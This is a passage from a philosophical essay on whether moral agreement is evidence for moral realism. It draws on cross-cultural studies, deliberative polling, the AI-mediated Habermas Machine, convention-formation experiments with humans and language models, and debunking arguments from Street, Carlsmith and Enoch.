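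People who approve of all seven values can still rank them in 5,040 different orders. Curry and colleagues found 18 further passages in which the values conflicted, and in nine of these, helping family conflicted with helping the group. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of feuds in Montenegro, where outsiders badly wanted the killing to stop but deeply respected a clan that kept trying to retaliate. These outsiders held both values but had no agreed way to choose between them.

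People everywhere can also share a value but differ on whom it covers. Bedouin who saw stealing an enemy's cattle as something to be proud of could still condemn theft from a friend. Much moral change, including the abolition of slavery, is a change in whom a norm protects, and a researcher who records only that people condemn theft would miss this kind of change.

Alfano and colleagues also report that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and regard healers as heroes, and that Pashtun families encourage children to steal because it shows self-reliance. They interpret such cases as competition between cooperative values, not as rejection of any of them. Curry and colleagues similarly say that people condemn a form of cooperation only when it interferes with a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. That may well be true, but it leaves few observations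 that could count against the theory, such as a society that condemns helping relatives even when nothing else is at stake.

The researchers could also find only the values they looked for. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether ready-made frameworks capture the full range of moral concerns outside the West, and starts instead from lists of acts that people expected a god to punish. Curry and colleagues leave out purity because they see no connection between it and cooperation, so they would not count the belief that eating a forbidden animal is among the worst things a person can do.

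### Whether it matters that you meant it

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. Some listeners heard that he did it deliberately or had a motive, and others that he did it by accident or had a reason to avoid it. They rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and what others would think of him.

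Overall, the odds of a judgement one point more severe were about five times as high when the act was intentional. The effect of intent was largest for theft (a factor of 20) and smallest for the food taboo (1.5). Across societies, it was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while there was no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. On Yasawa, people judged a man who had poisoned the well by mistake about as harshly as one who had done it on purpose.

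Yasawans may still be able to consider what other people are thinking. The review *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues compared indigenous Yasawans with Indo-Fijians and North Americans. The Yasawans judged accidental harm more severely than the others did, but their judgements also changed more when the researchers prompted them to focus on thoughts. Barrett and colleagues mention that some Pacific societies discourage people from speculating about others' reasons. A Yasawan may know that the poisoning was an accident but think it improper to emphasize this.

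In virtually every society, people were far more lenient towards someone who struck another person in self-defence, or to get past them to a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a good deal in some societies and nothing in others. No society excused a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief, which his community did not share, that this was a praiseworthy way to toughen the person up. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak form of belief in objective morality may therefore be nearly universal. But a relativist who thinks that each community's norms bind its own members would also refuse the excuse, since the man broke his own community's norm. To separate the two views, the researchers would need to ask about a man whose whole community agreed with him.

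With about 32 people per society, the results for any one place are uncertain, and *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* argues that both the theory and the methods have serious weaknesses. If the broad pattern holds, the disagreement is deep, because it concerns what makes someone guilty. It also bears on Kitcher's example of progress in punishment. Barrett and colleagues suggest that rules about intent may have grown more elaborate in large societies, where strangers had to judge disputes by explicit standards of evidence. A pragmatist would welcome this as a norm that developed to solve a new problem, but the study was not designed to test the explanation.

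### Dividing money in fifteen societies

People may not act on the values they state. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues therefore had people in fifteen small-scale societies play games for real money, and reported the results in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). In the ultimatum game, one player anonymously proposes how to divide a sum with another. Both keep their shares if the second player accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer.

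No society behaved like that, but the differences between societies were large. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families mostly provide for themselves, offered an average of 26 per cent, and the other players nearly always accepted. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who work in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules, offered 58 per cent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

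Average offers were higher where people bought and sold more, and where making a living required more cooperation with people outside the family. Differences between individuals, such as their wealth, did not consistently explain what they offered. This suggests that players were following the norms of their group. In a second round of studies, published in 2010, the researchers measured market integration by the share of their food that people bought, and again found more equal offers where that share was higher.

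These results fit the pragmatist argument well. People who trade with strangers have to find terms that both sides will accept, and they may carry the habit into a game with an anonymous partner. But the cause could also run the other way, if traders prefer to deal with communities that already treat strangers fairly. A third factor could also produce both, since missionaries and schools may bring ideas about equal sharing to the same villages that roads connect to markets. In the 2010 study, followers of a world religion tended to make higher offers on some measures. Statistical controls for education or income can reduce this problem, but with so few societies they cannot remove it. Researchers could learn more by comparing villages before and after a road reached them with similar villages that got no road. Laboratory researchers can assign people to conditions at random, but only to study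 norms that form in an hour or two.

Even if markets do cause higher offers, it doesn't follow that they make people fairer. A Machiguenga man who offers a quarter of the money to someone content to take it has broken no norm that either of them accepts.

### Philosophers after long reflection

Philosophers disagree about moral realism, though we might expect more agreement among them if reflection brought people to agree about morality. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and published the results as *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). About 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. In their 2009 survey of a narrower group, 56 per cent favoured realism. The 2020 survey did not define moral realism, so some of the 62 per cent may be realists only on the looser definition.

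The respondents were much more divided about what morality requires. About 32 per cent favoured deontology, which makes duties and rights central; 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They could choose more than one. Specialists have debated these theories for generations, with access to the same arguments, and none has won over a majority.

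Respondents agreed more about cases, as members of the National Commission had. About 82 per cent considered abortion permissible in an ordinary first-trimester case, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. But most respondents were educated people in rich countries where many others hold these views, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement came from reflection.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same broad pattern appeared in every country, though its strength varied. People were most willing to divert a runaway trolley towards one person and least willing to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers showed the same pattern, with about 63 per cent in favour of diverting the trolley and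 22 per cent in favour of pushing. They may have found good reasons for the distinction, or they may have kept the same intuition that everyone else starts with.

The survey therefore gives little support to the view that reflection, at least as philosophers practise it, leads to agreement. It doesn't refute Michael Smith, because the fully rational agents in his theory know far more than any philosopher. Pragmatists could add that philosophers mostly test theories against imagined cases rather than by living under them together. Philosophers also get little credit for agreeing with one another, which may make the profession look more divided than it is.

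### Quick answers and copied ones

Most survey respondents have not thought about the question for long. They hear it among hundreds of others and choose a number from 1 to 10. Someone who calls divorce unjustifiable may never have considered it before, or may live where it would be unwise to tell a stranger anything else. Such answers do not meet Rawls's conditions for considered judgements. A change in a country's average may mean that people changed their minds or that they became less afraid to say what they already thought.

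Researchers who compare societies also face Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied the customs from the same source. If every pair of *n* societies has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent societies. With a correlation of 0.1, 76 countries are about as informative as nine independent ones.

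Jackson and Medvedev's main result held after they adjusted for the distance between countries. But this adjustment can miss shared history. Australia is a long way from Britain, yet it took much of its law, language and religion from there. Most of the rich countries with strongly emancipative values have this kind of shared history, so they may be closer to one independent example of how wealth affects values than to twenty.

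## Experiments on deliberating groups and on conventions

Experimenters can reduce hasty answers by giving people time, information and someone to argue with before asking what they think. They can also keep groups apart so that none copies another. In some experiments the participants exchange arguments, as Habermas recommends, while in others they only interact repeatedly, without having to give reasons.

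### A weekend in Dallas

In a deliberative poll, people answer the same survey before and after discussing it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the chance to consider it properly. For a poll called America in One Room, he and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters from all over the United States to Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

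1. The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals concerned immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.
2. They received briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked the papers.
3. Over a long weekend they discussed the proposals in groups of about 13. Moderators tried not to reveal their own opinions. Each group also agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
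4. They rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. Nobody asked them to vote or to reach a consensus.

All but three finished. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times without the papers or the discussions, and their views hardly changed.

Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had chosen one end of the rating scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans the other. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26. By the researchers' count, 20 of the changes were still significant after comparison with the control group. The table gives average ratings for five of the proposals.

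| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

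The participants' views shifted differently on each issue, rather than simply meeting in the middle. On refugees, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, while Democrats moved further from the middle. On savings bonds, Democrats moved towards the Republicans. On oil and gas, support fell slightly in both parties, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

Fishkin and colleagues think that people depolarise because they have rarely had to take the other side's arguments seriously before. This fits their finding that the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

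It is harder to say how much of this agreement was moral. Democrats who became less supportive of the bonds and the higher wage worried about the national debt, and about setting one wage for places with very different economies. Someone could accept these points without changing her view of what society owes to children or the poor. On immigration, participants talked about relatives and acquaintances who were in the country illegally. These conversations may have changed how much participants cared about such people, or only what they believed would happen to them, and the ratings cannot distinguish between the two.

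### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the same people again in July 2020. They combined the ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average had fallen from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen back to 4.0. On the economy, it had risen from 4.3 to 4.8 over the weekend and then returned to 4.3. Compared with the control group, the participants seemed to show no lasting change in their policy opinions.

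They had expected people to drift back once they returned to their usual friends and news. They also argue that this hardly matters if the purpose is to advise a government, since the government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a consultation, but the drift matters a good deal if we want to know whether argument brings people to agree. The participants may have reached better opinions in Dallas and then forgotten the reasons for them, or they may have been responding to the company they were in. One could try to find out which by reminding some of them of the arguments a year later and seeing whether they returned to the opinions they held in Dallas.

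One difference, in voting intention, did last. In October 2020, 60 per cent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 45 and 41 per cent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and became more confident in their own opinions. But the control group had been about a third of a point more conservative on the policy score from the start, and more of its members had no education beyond high school. The researchers tried to allow for such differences by predicting each participant's vote from earlier answers, and participants in the middle of the scale still favoured Biden more than predicted. Even so, people who pay more attention to politics do not necessarily agree more about it.

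### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave the mediator's job to a pair of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to process and write text. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and they called their system the Habermas Machine. A group of about five people in Britain used it like this:

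1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted sixteen statements that the group might accept. The other predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose a winner as if the predicted rankings were votes.
3. The participants saw several statements produced in this way, ranked them, and wrote criticisms of the one that came top.
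4. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants ranked these too.

In a separate comparison, people preferred the system's statements 56 per cent of the time over statements by other participants, who could earn a bonus for writing popular ones. These human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the system was better than a professional mediator.

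People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also asked for opinions before and after the session. They measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. Average agreement rose by about eight points, as if one group in five had moved from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

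Other participants read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change, which suggests that exposure to opposing views is not enough to increase agreement. But these participants also could not write criticisms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the group statements. Tessler and colleagues found a similar shift in agreement when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than whether a machine provided it.

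The system gave minority opinions a weight of about 36 per cent in the revised statements, although people in the minority made up 29 per cent of the participants on average. Participants still tended to move towards the majority position. Support for it grew in roughly 30 per cent of discussions, while support for the minority position grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The researchers then recruited 200 people who were representative of the British population to discuss nine questions over three weeks. If argument leads people towards the same answer, groups that never meet should move in the same direction. An exploratory analysis found some evidence of this for five questions:

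- Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent.
- Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent.
- The evidence was weaker for smaller or less certain shifts towards national pride, a higher minimum wage and net-zero emissions.

Opinion on Brexit did not move. The asylum result also shows that people can move in the same direction without agreeing, since about half the participants still did not support the change.

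The groups could not copy one another, but they all read statements from the same system. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the system's statements leaned that way, but with so few groups they could have missed a modest influence. They also asked for opinions only immediately before and after the sessions, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted longer than those in Dallas.

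### How close they came to Habermas's conditions

Both designs meet some of the conditions of the ideal speech situation better than an ordinary meeting does. In Dallas the moderators kept discussion open to everyone, and confidential questionnaires made it easier to disagree with the group. Users of the Habermas Machine wrote in private, and each person's predicted ranking counted equally. A villager afraid of the large families could have used either method without much risk.

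Neither design included everyone affected. The Dallas sessions had no undocumented immigrants, because the organisers had invited only registered voters, and people hoping to seek asylum in Britain had no say in the British sessions. So the participants reached agreement on immigration without the people who had most at stake, whom Habermas would have included.

The Habermas Machine also leaves out most of the back-and-forth of an argument. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later paper on the system, concedes that its users never interact directly and that the original design set aside the quality of their information. If Ines and Tomas had used it to settle their catch limit, Ines could have criticised the group's draft, but she could not have asked Tomas what he meant.

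The system also selects statements by how many people are likely to endorse them, not by how good the reasons for them are. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, objects to this from Habermas's own theory. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. This seems right, because a mediator who looks for wording that everyone can accept makes Habermas's test of a norm easier to pass. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the system gives people a secondary role.

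Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* complains that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. That criticism is fair for the popularity of the statements but less fair for the changes of opinion, because the researchers trained the system only to write statements that people would endorse. Participants may also have endorsed statements they didn't deeply believe. The later paper explains that the "common ground" the system looks for consists of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them.

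The Habermas Machine used models based on DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, and current models might do better or worse. Researchers have since tried related designs. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants thought an issue through with an AI system before a group discussion. They changed their opinions more before the discussion than other participants did, but less during it than a control group. The total change was nearly the same with and without the AI, at 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups who divided money among charities were as satisfied without an AI facilitator as with one. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, to save them the effort of reading and writing. Agreement among the representatives does not by itself show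 that the arguments would have convinced the people they represent.

### Agreeing on a name for a face

Conventions can form without discussion. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli produced them in online groups of 24 to 96 people. In each round, a program paired the participants, showed both partners the same picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not, and then each saw what the other had typed. Participants did not know how many others were playing, and their only incentive was to match their current partner.

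When the program paired people at random from the whole group, everyone came to use the same name. When each person met only the same few neighbours, people in different parts of the network settled on different names.

A little algebra shows why random pairing leads to agreement. Suppose that a match earns *r*, a mismatch costs *c*, and a fraction *x* of the group uses the name Anna. Someone who types "Anna" can expect to earn

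*xr* − (1 − *x*)*c*

which rises with *x*. The more people use a name, the more it pays to use it, so a small lead that arises by chance tends to grow. Nothing in the formula depends on which name it is. If Clara had been ahead after the first few rounds, the group would probably have settled on Clara.

The groups with random pairing agreed on a name even though no name is correct. Agreement is almost certain in such a game whether or not there is anything to discover, so the likelihood ratio used earlier for realism is close to one, and the agreement is almost no evidence that there is something to discover. The same is true of any moral norm that people follow only because others do, though they may still feel strongly about it and be annoyed when someone breaks it.

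Such agreement can also be overturned without any argument. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues let groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name, then added confederates who always typed a different one. When the confederates made up about a quarter of the group, the others generally switched to their name, but smaller minorities mostly failed. The confederates gave no reasons, and any other name would have worked equally well. A historian who knew only that a determined minority had changed everyone's practice could not tell this case from one in which the minority was right.

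Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the game with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They used four models from 2023 and 2024. In each population, copies of one model played in random pairs, chose from a fixed list of names, and could use only their own last few rounds. The populations settled on a shared name, as human groups had. Committed minorities could overturn the convention, but how large they had to be varied widely with the model and the name being replaced.

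Some populations also chose the same name far more often than chance would predict, even when a single copy showed no preference for it at the start. The bias appeared only when copies interacted. For example, if copies give up one name slightly more quickly than another after a mismatch, that could lead the whole population to settle on the other. Asking a single copy for its first choice would not reveal this difference.

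Even independent agreement can therefore be misleading evidence for realism. These populations had no contact with one another, yet some reached the same arbitrary result because their members shared a disposition. Humans share dispositions too. If separate villages all come to favour relatives over strangers, the villagers may have learned something about what works, or they may merely have the same psychology.

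People and language models can also form conventions together. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), the effect of adding AI agents did not simply grow with their number. Some mixed groups converged strongly on expressions that were more abstract and drew less on human experience. From outside, such a consensus may look much like one people reached by themselves.

### When a rule can turn out badly

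Rules for sharing water differ from names because some of them leave people thirsty. This gives a group something to learn, but the group can still fail to learn it. Suppose there are two rules, and anyone who follows the better one gains an extra benefit *b* whatever the others do. The rewards for matching are as before. Following the better rule then pays only if the fraction of people who already follow it is greater than

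1/2 − *b*/(2(*r* + *c*))

If a match earns 2, a mismatch loses 1 and the extra benefit is 0.6, this fraction is 40 per cent. A group in which nearly everyone follows the worse rule will stay with it, even if every member knows the other rule is better.

In a 1990 study of tacit coordination, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked each person in groups of 14 to 16 to choose a number from 1 to 7. Players earned more when the lowest number in their group was high, but less if their own number was above the lowest. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. The players knew all this and saw the lowest number after every round. The lowest number soon fell to 1 in every group, because a high number earned less if even one cautious player chose a low one, and nobody wanted to take that risk. This shared practice, with results that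 everyone could see, led people to agree on the worst of the possible conventions.

The experiment in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, had a better outcome. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between two communities and then decided how much to pay into their community's common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. In a community of ten, each token paid in returned 1.6 tokens to the community but 0.16 to the person who paid it, so members earned more by keeping their tokens. In one of the two communities, members could also spend tokens to punish or reward one another.

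At first, about two thirds of the participants chose the community without punishment. Contributions there collapsed, while in the community with punishment they rose until nearly everyone was contributing nearly everything. By the end, almost all participants had moved to the community with punishment, and most of the newcomers contributed and helped enforce the norm.

This is probably as close as a laboratory can come to an experiment in living. In several separate groups, people who began with different preferences tried two sets of rules, saw the results and came to agree. It helped that they could see what people in both communities earned, and that anyone could move without waiting for the others. Van Huyck's players had neither advantage. The two experiments support Mill's view that people need to be able to compare ways of living.

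Talking can also help. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had people draw on a common resource that, like the fish in the bay, yielded less if they took too much. Groups that could talk between rounds agreed on limits and earned far more than groups that could not, even when nobody could enforce the limits. These groups could also see in the next round whether a limit had worked, while users of the Habermas Machine had no such test for their opinions on prisons.

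The same rules have different effects in different places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter had students in sixteen places play a similar game with a common fund. In some, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, and the chance to punish did less to raise contributions. If the communities in the 2006 experiment had consisted of such people, fewer participants might have wanted to move.

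In all these games the experimenters defined success and measured it in money. The participants could therefore learn which rules served that end, but they had little chance to learn whether it was worth pursuing. This is the same objection Arras raised against Dewey. Someone who thought it wrong to punish people for keeping their own money could have stayed in the first community on principle. He would have earned less, but the results would not have shown that he was wrong.

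## Whether agents inside the world could know norms independent of it

The villagers who share a well have no experimenter to decide what counts as success. If some norms hold whatever anyone thinks of them, the villagers have to discover them from inside the world, starting with opinions that came from their biology and upbringing.

### Stepping back

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, describes objectivity as a method of understanding. To understand something more objectively, we step back from our present view of it and form a new conception of the world that includes us and that view. We then treat the old view as an appearance, which we can confirm or correct using the new conception. We can repeat this for as long as it helps.

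Physics is the great success of the method. People first realised that they see and feel things because those things act on their bodies. They then noticed that the properties causing these perceptions also affect other objects, and exist when nobody perceives them, so the properties need not resemble the way they look or feel. Finally, they tried to describe the properties in terms that do not depend on human senses. Suppose a villager puts one hot hand and one cold hand into the same bucket, and the water feels cool to the hot hand and warm to the cold one. Once she takes the temperatures of her hands into account, she can explain both feelings by a single water temperature.

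Nagel thinks we can take the same step with values, although it then leads to a new set of values rather than a new description of the world. From outside, some of our reasons still look good, others look like mere appearances, and we may find reasons we had missed. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain is a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why his groaning neighbour's pain should make him want the neighbour to have one. Nagel finds the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful, and the man can see that if he regards himself as one patient among several.

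From a detached enough point of view, nothing may seem to matter. Nagel replies that nobody has to get values from that view alone. We start with how things appear to people with particular points of view, just as physicists start with what people see. That fairly describes how we reason about such cases. But the feelings in the villager's hands are evidence about the water in the bucket because the water causes them. Likewise, Nagel's method will lead to more accurate views about value only if how value appears to us is somehow connected to what is valuable.

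### The missing premise

One could argue from the position of embedded agents that they cannot know objective norms:

1. An embedded agent has no view of the world from outside.
2. Objective norms do not depend on the attitudes of the agents they bind.
3. An agent can know what does not depend on its attitudes only by viewing the world from outside.
4. So no embedded agent knows any objective norms.

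The third step is false. The distance to the moon does not depend on anyone's attitudes either, and astronomers worked it out from the ground by comparing the moon's position in the sky as seen from different places. They could do this because light from the moon reaches the earth. People also remain inside the world when they step back in the way Nagel describes.

The argument therefore needs another premise, about how norms differ from the moon. Joe Carlsmith's story about a robot supplies one.

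### Rosie and the envelope

Rosie lives in a simulation created by Eccentric Ed. She aims to make her world as good as possible, as measured by a scoring rule written on paper in an envelope on Ed's desk, outside the simulation. Nobody, including Ed, has ever opened the envelope, and nobody knows how the rule got there.

Ed also gave Rosie her intuitions and desires. He chose them by calling Angela Merkel and asking what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel said helium, so Rosie feels that helium is worth making. Ed explains all this to Rosie and promises to open the envelope in a hundred simulated years and tell her how well she has done.

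Carlsmith thinks Rosie should admit that she has no idea what is in the envelope. Merkel would have thought of helium whatever the envelope contained. The likelihood ratio, used earlier to weigh agreement as evidence for realism, is therefore 1 here, and Rosie's feelings don't change the odds. If somebody had drawn the rule at random from a hat containing a trillion rules, only one of which favoured helium, the probability that it favoured helium would be one in a trillion both before and after Rosie consulted her feelings.

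Further reflection will not help her. Bringing her intuitions into reflective equilibrium will only give her more coherent reasons for making helium. If she ignores her intuitions and relies on logic, she will find that a rule favouring oxygen is just as consistent as one favouring helium. She will not learn more by meeting other robots, or by building new ones and asking their opinions, because nothing in the envelope has influenced them either. Even if a thousand robots all favoured helium, that might only be because Ed had made them the same way.

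It would also make no difference if the envelope could not have contained any other rule. The billionth digit of pi could not have been any other digit, but a feeling that it is 9 is no evidence if it came from the digit Merkel associates with apple pie. Nor would it help if Rosie could not easily have had different attitudes because the simulation would run only if she loved helium. If the envelope favours something else, her error is only harder to avoid, and if it favours helium, she is right but had no reason to expect to be.

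Ed is outside Rosie's world, but he knows no more about the rule than she does. If he opened the envelope and typed the rule into the simulation, she could read it without leaving her world. She doesn't know the rule because nothing connects her to the envelope's contents, and being outside would not by itself connect her to them.

### Norms that cause nothing

According to the standard version of non-naturalist realism, we are in Rosie's position. On this view, moral facts cause nothing, so they had no part in causing our moral opinions, whether those came from our genes, our parents or a philosophy seminar. Carlsmith remarks that if eating bricks were good and happiness were not, we would have the same opinions as now and notice nothing wrong.

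The missing premise cannot simply be that we know only what affects us. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, points out that we can know there will be a newspaper tomorrow, although tomorrow's newspaper has no effects today. The publisher's present activities explain both our belief and the newspaper. In general, there are three ways in which beliefs and facts could be connected so that it is no accident when they match:

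- The facts help to explain the beliefs, as the moon helps to explain what astronomers believe about it.
- The beliefs help to explain the facts, as people's beliefs help to set the price of a diamond.
- Something else explains both, as the publisher does.

Standard non-naturalists hold that moral facts cause nothing and do not depend on what we think, so they cannot use the first or second connection. The third also looks unavailable for the most basic norms, since nothing in the natural world makes it true that pain is bad.

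Schechter thinks that many arguments of this kind are weaker than they look. If moral beliefs fail some test for knowledge, a realist could reply that they may still be true and justified, which is most of what we wanted. Schechter takes more seriously the demand to explain why our moral beliefs would be mostly true. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, we look for a cause, even though every exact sequence of a hundred tosses is equally unlikely, at about one chance in 10<sup>30</sup>. It would be similarly striking if our moral beliefs were mostly true when they could easily have been mostly false.

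A realist can explain part of this. Perhaps we judge cases by applying principles that are roughly correct, such as that causing needless suffering is wrong. But then she has to explain how we came to have correct principles and not others. Schechter concludes that realists who cannot explain this have to count that failure against their view. The view's advantages might still outweigh it.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

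Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, had already put a similar problem in terms of evolution. A creature that treated danger as a reason to approach would soon die, and one that attacked its young would leave few descendants. Natural selection therefore favoured basic tendencies to stay alive, protect one's children and return favours, long before anyone could put these into words. Our considered judgements grew out of such tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt they ought to kill other men's children. Street calls these claims speculative but thinks the outline is secure.

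A realist has to say how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value, and Street thinks both possible answers are bad.

If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to independent norms, our values have drifted like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and is left to the wind and tide. We might have arrived at the truth, but only by extraordinary luck. One reply is that reflection lets us steer. Street answers that we can assess evaluative judgements only by using other evaluative judgements, which have the same suspect origin.

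If there is a relation, presumably it is that our ancestors survived because they could recognise truths about value. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a simpler one. People who thought they should look after their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. It also accounts for our tendency to favour our own group over outsiders. Many people now think that tendency is mistaken, so they cannot explain it by saying that our ancestors recognised a truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist's hypothesis and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

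Rosie has no ancestors, so the problem does not depend on evolution. Schafer (2016), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments, Explanatory Structure, and Anti-Realism*, notes that the argument needs only some purely natural explanation of our moral judgements. An explanation based on upbringing or local custom would work equally well.

It also doesn't matter much that irrelevant things influenced our beliefs, since that is true of nearly everything we believe. Schechter imagines going for a walk because the sun came out, and learning from a menu that an ice cream shop sells knishes. The weather has nothing to do with knishes, but his belief is justified because he read the menu. The problem for the non-naturalist is that nothing similar connects our moral beliefs to moral facts. Even if biologists found that evolution had hardly affected our values, this would not show that moral facts had affected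 them instead.

### Luck and the witch

David Enoch accepts that moral facts do not cause our moral beliefs, and looks for something else that could connect the two. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he proposes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution led us to value things that promote survival, so on his account our values are roughly right, although we did not get them by detecting what is good.

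Carlsmith agrees that a third factor can make Rosie's attitudes trustworthy. In his example, a witch throws a dart at the periodic table and hits helium. She then puts a rule in favour of helium into the envelope and makes Merkel associate helium with apple pie. If Rosie knows this, her love of helium is excellent evidence about the envelope, because she would have loved something else if the envelope had favoured something else.

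Enoch's proposal has no equivalent of the witch, since nothing in it both makes survival good and directs evolution towards survival. He takes it as a basic moral truth that survival is good, and evolution happens to promote it. Carlsmith compares this to Rosie announcing that, fortunately, the envelope does favour whatever Merkel associates with apple pie. He also cites Andreas Mogensen's criticism that Enoch has only moved the coincidence. Enoch himself admits that "a miracle remains" and that this makes realism somewhat less plausible. He thinks one coincidence is a great improvement on a separate one for every moral belief, but one was enough to undermine Rosie's claim.

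Even if survival is good, we can infer little else about morality from that. Suppose the rule in the envelope favours oxygen. Rosie's love of helium is then remarkably close, given all the things the rule could have favoured, but she has no way to work out that oxygen is the right gas. Similarly, the villagers might be right to value survival and still have no way to discover whether water shares should depend on need alone or also on work.

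Pain looks like a better case for the realist, since disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful. This dislike explains why we judge pain to be bad, and it may also make pain bad. But it does so only if there is a norm that sensations people dislike are bad, and we would have made the same judgements without that norm.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) replies to Street's dilemma. He argues that realists can accept one side of it if a certain normative claim, roughly that pleasure is usually good, is true, and the other side if the claim is false. If he is right, evolution raises no new problem for realists. Rosie could likewise say that either the envelope favours helium or it doesn't, but she still wouldn't know which.

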